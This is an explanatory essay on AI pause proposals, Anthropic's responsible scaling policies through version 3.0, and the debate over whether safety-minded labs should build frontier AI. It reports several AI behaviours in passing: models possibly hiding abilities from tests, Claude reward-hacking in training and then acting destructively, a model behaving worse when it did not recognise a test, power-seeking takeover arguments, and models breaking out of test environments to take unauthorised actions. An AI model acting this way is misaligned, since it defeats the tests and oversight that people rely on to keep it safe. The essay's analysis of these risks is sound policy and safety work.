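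Campaigners have since been more explicit about when a pause would end. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) called for a halt until "we know how to build [AI systems] safely" and can keep them under democratic control. In 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. A later post, *Deconfusing Pauses*, recommends distinguishing a long-term moratorium, which needs unprecedented international cooperation, from measures that only slow AI down, which one country could adopt alone.

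Even with clearer terms, people would still disagree about most of the forecasts. After the debate, Manheim wrote that Belrose had convinced him that most of the differences were "predictive, rather than about values". This seems right for a short pause, where people disagreed mainly about deception, hardware and China, but it is less true of a very long one. Barnett gave substantial weight to people alive now, who might die before AI could help cure their diseases. Bostrom had calculated that a utilitarian who cared equally about all future people might accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett would reject that trade even if he accepted the same forecasts.

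### What the extra time would achieve

Most of the disagreement about shorter pauses was about what people would do with the time and whether it would make them safer. Anna and Ben, the imaginary planners who assumed different benefits from a year of safety research, faced the same question. Yudkowsky raised it in TIME, where he said he would support a six-month moratorium if it were part of a plan for humanity to survive, but "There isn't any such plan." The March letter included a plan for writing safety rules, but it didn't explain why rules written in six months would control systems that, by its own account, nobody could understand.

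The anonymous researcher gave the clearest test of a pause, which is whether it lets people do better than they otherwise would have. Becoming more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change this researcher's opinion, because a pause could make things better or worse in either case. Manheim thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to build institutions that would outlast it. Belrose expected a pause to produce little except bad theory.

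Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* that a lot depended on whether better models would make alignment research easier, and he wanted a broad survey of alignment researchers. The few he had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. That suggests they would have had enough to do during a pause in 2023, but they might have learned more in the same time from a stronger model.

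## Responsible scaling policies against a pause, 2023 to 2026

People in the 2023 pause debate disagreed about how dangerous the next models would be, which nobody could observe yet. In September 2023, ARC Evals, the group now called METR, proposed that AI companies decide in advance which observations would make them stop. Under this kind of policy, called a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company would test its models for dangerous abilities. If it found such abilities before it had the safeguards to handle them, it would stop building stronger models until those safeguards were in place.

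METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* presented such policies as acceptable to both sides. Development would halt if tests confirmed the fears of people who expected danger soon, and would otherwise continue, as people who thought the worry premature wanted. METR acknowledged that this would work only if the tests were accurate.

### How the policy was meant to work

METR wanted companies to state which test results would show that their safeguards were no longer enough, what safeguards they would then need, and how they would run the tests. It also wanted them to say whether they were prepared to pause and how outsiders could check that they were following their policies.

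Suppose a company's model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The company would have to keep users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model's weights. If it couldn't control what users did, it shouldn't deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it should secure them as well as possible and develop no more models with that ability. For an AI that could cause human extinction or automate AI research, METR thought adequate safeguards might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, so a policy might require an indefinite pause.

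Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's text. Anthropic (2023) divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the model sometimes gave out dangerous information, but too unreliably to be much help. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

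Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and to set the warning threshold about sixfold below the dangerous level. For example, if danger began at 600 units, the threshold would be 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but its next test would come at 396, above the threshold and still below the dangerous level. Anthropic would also test every three months, in case someone had found ways to get more out of an existing model.

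Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic would pause training and investigate if a test indicated dangerous capabilities before the safeguards were ready. If the result was a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before continuing. If the danger was real, it would wait for the safeguards, and if the model had already crossed the capability threshold, it would secure the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

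Both texts allowed exceptions. METR suggested that a company might continue scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried every other way to stop them, including lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own.

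### Hubinger, Christiano and Karnofsky

The best-known supporters of RSPs had different reasons. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, saw RSPs as the workable form of a pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He also argued that companies would agree more readily to give up future profits than present ones. He set out a plan in which companies would adopt RSPs voluntarily and governments would then make them law, but he called it only one way things could go well, and not necessarily what he expected.

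Hubinger's plan relied on a distinction between what a model could do if it tried and what it would try to do. He thought careful researchers could test a model's abilities reliably, and that these tests would be enough while models were too weak to take over. Nobody could yet reliably test whether a more powerful model would turn against people, so he wanted the rules to block such models until researchers understood their internal workings well enough to rule out deception.

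Paul Christiano, who had developed much of the RSP idea with METR, thought an enforced global pause would reduce risk more than RSPs would. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he said a pause would have to last a long time and restrict the production of computing hardware, and he didn't expect governments to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger. He supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they would make it harder.

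Christiano guessed that very good RSPs could cut the risk tenfold. One commenter called this wild, and estimated that even a strong international treaty would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. The commenter thought the outcome depended mostly on how hard alignment was, and that if it was very hard, a few more years of work probably wouldn't be enough. Christiano replied that his estimate assumed international regulation, not just voluntary policies, and that good RSPs would require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. He also accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% risk of extinction.

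Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, saw RSPs as a compromise. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate global pause covering larger models, better algorithms and more AI chips, and he thought a series of such pauses might reasonably last decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at 10% to 90% if people built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

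Few people shared Karnofsky's views, so he worried about ending up with a partial pause. Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could win over people who thought the danger was distant or manageable. Once they had agreed that some test result would justify stopping, they could argue about which one. Siméon Campos, a critic of RSPs, objected that this was a compromise only with people less worried than Karnofsky, because it offered little to those who were more worried. Karnofsky said he had meant that kind of compromise, because he thought it the most likely to lead to progress.

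### The objections of October 2023

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Campos, who was helping to write technical standards for AI, compared RSPs with risk management in other dangerous industries. Campos pointed out that American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world, without saying whether that meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had judged badly or been unlucky. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the think tank IAPS, also recommended that companies set risk thresholds that others could verify.

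Campos also believed that companies would miss dangers they had not thought to test for, as the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima had surprised engineers. He wanted risk estimates from independent experts and a systematic search for hazards. The forecasters and safety researchers he asked informally put the chance of an ASL-3 system causing extinction at more than 1% a year, and some put it as high as 5%. He knew these people, so their estimates are weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

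He was especially critical of METR's suggested exception, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals, so any of them could use the clause to justify continuing.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, challenged Hubinger's claim that researchers could test models' abilities reliably. People keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, such as prompting them to reason step by step or connecting them to other software, so a model could become dangerous after passing its tests. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his claim. He still thought such gains were small compared with those from larger models, and that a company could give its strongest model only to partners whose uses it could test.

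Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, doubted that companies would stop. He argued that if they decided for themselves when their models were safe, competition would still push them not to pause, or to resume quickly if they did. He wanted outside bodies to make that decision and to require proof of safety before development continued.

Other critics thought RSPs gave companies political cover. In October 2023 campaigners founded Control AI to influence the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where they expected governments to endorse RSPs. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims credit for a final statement that endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies. This is the group's own account, and the largest companies still published safety policies for the summit. PauseAI (2023) organised a protest at the summit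 to demand an immediate and indefinite pause.

On 26 October METR revised its text, partly because readers worried that it would present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. In the new version, METR said explicitly that voluntary promises would not be enough and that RSPs should not replace regulation.

### The assumptions in dispute

Responsible scaling policies relied on tests revealing dangerous abilities before those abilities caused a catastrophe. People on both sides wrote about this assumption in 2023. METR warned that nobody was sure they could build tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Anthropic wrote that a misaligned ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities, much as Yudkowsky feared. Christiano came closest to a testable forecast when he put the chance at well over 90% that Anthropic's ASL-3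 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe.

The policies also depended on companies keeping their promises when doing so became expensive. Christiano wrote that his main concern was whether companies would adopt good policies and carry them out. Hubinger's point about future profits adds to that concern, because a promise that costs a company little today can cost it a lot later. Aguirre did not expect companies to keep their promises, but neither he nor the supporters said how long a company would have to keep its promise before he should change his mind.

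The supporters' third assumption was that voluntary rules would lead to law. Hubinger said this was his main disagreement with Campos, and complained that Campos had spent most of his post showing that existing RSPs were inadequate, which Hubinger already accepted. Campos thought AI would become very dangerous before governments had time to correct weak rules, while Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments repeated chances to strengthen them. The disagreement depended on their threat models, because a fast takeoff could leave time for only one attempt at regulation.

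### Version 3.0

Anthropic gradually widened its exception. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), the company still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it now said it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the danger from its own models and press the American government to act.

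Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the old scheme on 24 February 2026. The table compares the old scheme with version 3.0, drawing on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release | No commitment to pause |
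| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months, including some internal models |

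Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it would report its own progress. It promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost about the same, and to follow its own recommendations to the industry if it could be confident that its rivals were following them too. It kept the officer responsible for the policy and the anonymous channel for staff to report violations. Anthropic has since made smaller updates to the policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

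Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Scott Alexander had used similar reasoning in 2015 to argue that careful researchers should not publish their work. Anthropic used it to justify continuing to build, but this also requires that rivals be close behind and less careful, and that Anthropic's research reduce the risk by more than its models add to it.

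### Why Anthropic said the old policy had failed

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the change. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models reached what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.

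Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the drafting of version 3.0, thought this ambiguity undermined the original plan. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR's exception was based on the assumption that people would listen if a company announced an immediate danger. Karnofsky now thought that if Anthropic stopped alone on such weak evidence, it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

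Karnofsky also saw no way for Anthropic to put the next safeguards in place in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require Anthropic by then to protect its model weights from attackers backed by governments. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called its own highest security level "currently not possible".

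Karnofsky said this created enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself. Williams and Freund also thought the old policy, which was meant to make safety tests matter, gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

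Karnofsky thought the RSP had worked better when its goals were difficult but achievable. Anthropic had become much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took cooperation between many departments with other priorities, and he believed the RSP had made it happen. He said a voluntary pause had never been one of his main aims for RSPs, and he wished the first version had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause alone.

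### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was better for Anthropic to announce the change than to break its commitments quietly later. But he argued that Anthropic had still broken promises people had relied on, and that only statements of intent remained. The 2024 exception had applied when a rival was ahead of Anthropic in crossing a threshold and Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic might cross a dangerous threshold first.

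Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy with its board's approval, and Williams and Freund conclude that all its commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic employees had often described the policy as more binding than that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. In 2023 Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. In 2026 he said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that Anthropic could still change them.

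Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, acknowledged that much of the original text and many statements by staff had made the commitments seem more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that version 3.0 was a U-turn. Thomas's account fits the evidence better, since Anthropic had told the British government how important the pause commitment was.

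Some who accused Anthropic of breaking its promise didn't want it to keep the old policy. Habryka thought the policy had been unworkable from the start for a company with Anthropic's aims, and that dropping it was right. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he didn't base this view on the old promise.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but became more favourable as they studied it. They preferred an honest policy to a commitment Anthropic would not keep, and they valued the new reports on internal models. They still worried that the new version made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They also said that Anthropic would largely be judging its own work, and that if it really believed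 only collective action could solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Which predictions held up

Aguirre's prediction about competition has held up well. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy, also claimed to have been right. But Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment. The episode shows that the company would withdraw a promise that put it at a competitive disadvantage. It doesn't show what the company would do with clear evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

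Campos was right that the thresholds were too vague. A numerical limit on risk would have made it clearer what to do about uncertainty, though it would not have removed it. Scientists who can't tell how much a model helps a novice make a weapon can't reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe either. In the approach Campos recommended, a company fails if it can't show that the risk is below the limit. Anthropic followed roughly that rule when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, but it would not commit to following it at the higher levels unless other companies did too, because the safeguards there might require a long pause.

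Campos had also suggested in 2023 that companies separate what they would do alone from what they thought would make AI safe, and promise to do more if their competitors did the same. Version 3.0 adopted much of that structure. Campos wanted it to make clear that voluntary policies were inadequate, and Karnofsky said in 2026 that this message to regulators was mostly true.

The supporters were partly right about how other companies and lawmakers would respond. METR had hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted policies broadly similar to its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed its example. California, New York and the European Union then passed rules requiring AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

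However, Hubinger's plan also needed governments to make companies stop when they couldn't meet the required standard, and in 2023 he worried that any of its steps could fail. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. Hubinger said that people should now have less confidence in the original case for RSPs, because it depended on them becoming regulation. This fits Campos's fear that the law would move too slowly, though governments may still get the repeated chances that Hubinger predicted.

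Nobody knows whether voluntary policies made stricter laws less likely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Thomas replied that the aim had been to make such regulation more likely by showing that the rules worked in practice. He conceded that this had failed, partly because companies could not specify sensible thresholds years in advance.

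It also remains unclear whether tests will reveal danger in time. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place before anyone had shown that its models were dangerous enough to need them, as the early alarm was meant to ensure. But this is little evidence that tests would catch a model that hides its abilities. In 2023 people worried mostly that tests would miss a danger or raise false alarms. Anthropic had a different problem with its biology tests, which its models passed without anyone being able to agree on what that meant.

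The failure of the pause commitment doesn't show that campaigning for an immediate pause would have worked better. Karnofsky thinks governments were even less interested in such a pause than in conditional rules. Habryka replies that the AI safety community put most of its money and talent into tests and company commitments, so it never made a comparable effort to persuade governments to slow AI down.

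## Whether safety-minded companies should build frontier AI

In February 2026 Anthropic justified dropping its commitment to pause by arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Its founders had reasoned similarly when they started the company. They left OpenAI in 2021 to put safety first, and Anthropic is now one of the leading developers of the technology they were worried about. People who share their fears disagree about whether Anthropic's role has made a catastrophe less likely.

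### Anthropic's case for building

Anthropic's argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. Researchers can do some of the most important safety work only on the most capable models.
3. A leading company can influence its rivals' practices and the laws that governments pass.
4. It is therefore better for careful people to be at the front than to leave it to others.

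In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the claim that AI is coming anyway. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Funding was not about to run out either. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said in a statement to the US Senate that AI still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider.

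Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case for working on frontier models. The company expected that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model can't do well.

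Anthropic recognised that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. It released Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off a boom anyway. This supports Anthropic's view that one company's restraint achieves little, although several of Anthropic's founders had helped build the models that led to ChatGPT.

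Amodei calls the third step a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) explains how it is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its risk reports help the public judge the industry. Good practices also attract good staff. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

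He also acknowledged that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy overall, and said the company had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

### The charge of acceleration

The critics argue, and Amodei acknowledges, that another strong competitor makes everyone else hurry, leaving less time to solve alignment or pass laws. Rivals do copy some of Anthropic's safety practices, but if those practices would not control a superhuman AI, the world gets little protection in return for the lost time.

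Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety standards, which he considers "woefully inadequate". He also cites Amodei's remark that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore keep some of its influence while putting less pressure on its rivals.

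Other critics trace the damage to the founders' time at OpenAI. One, relying heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, calls the founders "moderate accelerationists". Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train. Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a computer containing 10,000, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he argued that going as fast as possible and delaying the release would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before anyone caught up.

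OpenAI's lead didn't last. In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan and other future founders of Anthropic published their work on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers that June. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model.

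The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. Hao's account gives this some support, because Google's leaders did not follow Dean's advice until ChatGPT frightened them. But it also shows that researchers elsewhere wanted to build such models, so the delay without OpenAI might have been shorter than the critic guesses. Even if Anthropic's founders sped up AI while at OpenAI, that doesn't settle whether starting Anthropic was a mistake, because by 2021 the scaling laws were public and OpenAI could continue without the founders.

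### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wanted frontier models for research could limit how much it accelerated AI development by building them but not being the first to release them. Several people thought Anthropic had promised to do this.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reported a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would offer the public only second-best ones and let others release more capable models first. According to a critic who collected these accounts, Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which was also an early investor, had the same impression.

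Anthropic's first releases fitted this description. Claude 2, for example, was substantially weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and it has regularly released frontier models since.

Some employees replied that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment. One said the company had generally been trying to follow the policy a couple of years earlier. The public record is consistent with this. In 2023 the company wrote only that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and it explained why it had delayed releasing Claude without promising to delay later models.

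The evidence that Anthropic broke a promise is weak, since nobody has published a written one. The evidence that its leadership gave a misleading impression is stronger, because people with good reason to listen carefully came away with the same understanding. They may have mistaken a description of current plans for a promise, or Amodei may have let them believe it was one. Either way, Anthropic's strategy changed. Releasing second-best models puts less pressure on rivals, while leading the field gives a company more influence over them, and by 2026 Amodei was defending the benefits of leading.

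### Whether careful engineering is enough

The disagreement about Anthropic depends heavily on what it would take to make a powerful AI safe. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the view that competent, reasonably cautious developers can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He thinks the race to the top makes sense only if this theory is true.

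In his January essay, Amodei rejected the view that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He summarised the usual argument for that view: developers train an AI on many different tasks, such as writing programs and designing drugs, and power helps with nearly all of them, so the AI learns to seek power and eventually takes it from people.

Amodei thought this argument tacitly assumed that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggested that a model instead absorbs many humanlike personalities from the text it learns from, and that later training mostly selects among them. Amodei still thought a model could go badly wrong, for example by picking up a rebellious character from science fiction or reasoning its way to an extreme moral conclusion.

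One of Amodei's examples shows why he thought careful work could help. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in a training environment where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its training environments. Cheating then no longer implied that Claude was bad. But Amodei thought training probably contained a vast number of such traps, some of which might become evident only when it was too late.

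Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals was irrelevant. He said pessimists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to follow, but an AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred such things, has just as much use for the world's factories and energy. Mowshowitz added that power is useful for almost any aim, and that the quirks of current models should matter less as models become more capable. One commenter thought Amodei had described the predicted behaviour fairly but was wrong to call it a hidden assumption, because the pessimists had carefully argued for it.

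This answers Amodei's complaint about a single goal. It is less effective against the rest of his objection, that models may not choose their actions purely by calculating what best achieves their goals. Yudkowsky's example assumes a superintelligence that does choose this way. He and other pessimists have argued elsewhere that sufficiently capable systems will, and evidence from today's models can't refute a prediction about much stronger ones. Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei considered AI at about the level of a "country of geniuses" and largely ignored what those geniuses might build next.

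This dispute is hard to settle by observation. Amodei acknowledged that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it did not identify its situation as a test, it behaved worse. Amodei hopes that interpretability, the study of what a network is computing, will reveal what tests miss.

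Anthropic has never said what test result would make it stop building frontier AI. In 2023 it said it would act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary, and would "sound the alarm" if safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe. In November 2026 Amodei said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Risk removed and risk added

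The argument about Anthropic can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic, rather than a rival, builds the first AI capable of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is *a* if Anthropic builds it and *r* if a rival does so without having learned anything from Anthropic. Copying Anthropic's research and practices lowers the rival's risk by *d*. Anthropic's presence also brings this AI forward by *m* months, and each lost month adds *c* to the risk. Anthropic then makes the world safer if

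*p*(*r* − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*d* > *mc*

The left side is the risk that a safer leader and its influence remove, and the right side is the risk that faster progress adds. The table uses invented numbers to compare two views. Both assume that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first and that it speeds up progress by 12 months, with each month adding 0.3 percentage points of risk.

| | Careful engineering works | Misalignment is the default |
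|---|---|---|
| Risk if a rival is first (*r*) | 20% | 80% |
| Risk if Anthropic is first (*a*) | 8% | 77% |
| Reduction in a rival's risk (*d*) | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| Total risk removed | 6 points | 2 points |
| Total risk added | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Net effect of Anthropic | 2.4 points safer | 1.6 points more dangerous |

The two views lead to opposite answers because they differ on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. Anthropic's care removes more than half of the risk on the first view but hardly any on the second. As in Anna and Ben's dispute over a pause, the overall level of risk doesn't determine the answer. If the risk were 80% for a rival and 68% for Anthropic, the gap would again be 12 points and Anthropic would be worth having, provided its influence was at least as strong as in the second column.

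Whether Anthropic does more good than harm also depends on how far it brings dangerous AI forward. The limit is 20 months on the first view and just under 7 months on the second. A pessimist about alignment could therefore support Anthropic if AI would arrive nearly as fast without it, and an optimist could oppose it after concluding that it had brought dangerous AI forward by two years.

Anthropic's case for building frontier AI requires it to have a large effect on its rivals' safety practices but only a small effect on their speed, and these requirements are in some tension. Both could be met, since a rival might copy a safety test to recruit staff while building models at the pace it had already planned. But rivals have a stronger commercial reason to respond to a better Anthropic product than to copy its safety practices.

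The inequality also assumes that only the first dangerous AI matters. Amodei wrote in January that the worst companies could endanger everyone even if the best had excellent practices. In that case, a safe leader also has to influence the least careful developer or build AI that protects people from everyone else's. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, but this works only if defence can keep up with attack, which OpenAI's founders also assumed in 2015.

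### Influence or a common cause

The most obvious evidence for Anthropic's influence is that other companies followed its responsible scaling policy with similar ones. But they might have done so without Anthropic. METR was already promoting the idea, and the British government asked leading companies the same questions about their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit, so similar answers are unsurprising. Anthropic's response included *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. New laws have since given companies another reason to publish such plans.

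Anthropic may still have made a difference, because governments and METR could point to a working example. To separate the two explanations, it would help to find a practice Anthropic introduced before any outside body asked for it, and to learn from its rivals' internal records why they copied it. Amodei's story about job candidates describes a plausible mechanism, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

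Amodei's technical examples are somewhat better evidence. He says other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI. Some have also added classifiers, separate programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies give up some money by adding these, since they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users on some of Anthropic's models. But not every company has added them, and Amodei fears that those that have may remove them to save money. Even he expects laws to be needed where safety measures are expensive to copy.

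Anthropic's influence on those laws is also disputed. It supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the disclosure laws that California and New York passed. Critics accuse it of trying to weaken the RAISE Act and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, for example by opposing enforcement before any harm had occurred. Amodei's general defence is that badly designed rules waste time without improving safety and can turn people against regulation. But if Anthropic made useful laws weaker, part of its influence counts against the case for building frontier AI.

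### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly".

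Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". In a passage quoted by Calcalist, he explained that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

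In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to lead to that. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had seen little of how it makes decisions. He left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

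Coxon's colleagues confirmed much of what he had written about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree".

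Hubinger and Coxon both think AI could kill everyone, yet Hubinger stayed in the industry and Coxon left. This fits the inequality, because the size of the danger doesn't determine whether Anthropic reduces it. Hubinger's admission still weakens the company's case. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, there is less reason to think its superintelligence would be much safer than a rival's. Marks also pointed out that models from several developers had recently broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems. Nolan reports that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions. Nobody can say which company was safer without knowing how often this happened at each, but Anthropic's care had not been enough to prevent it.

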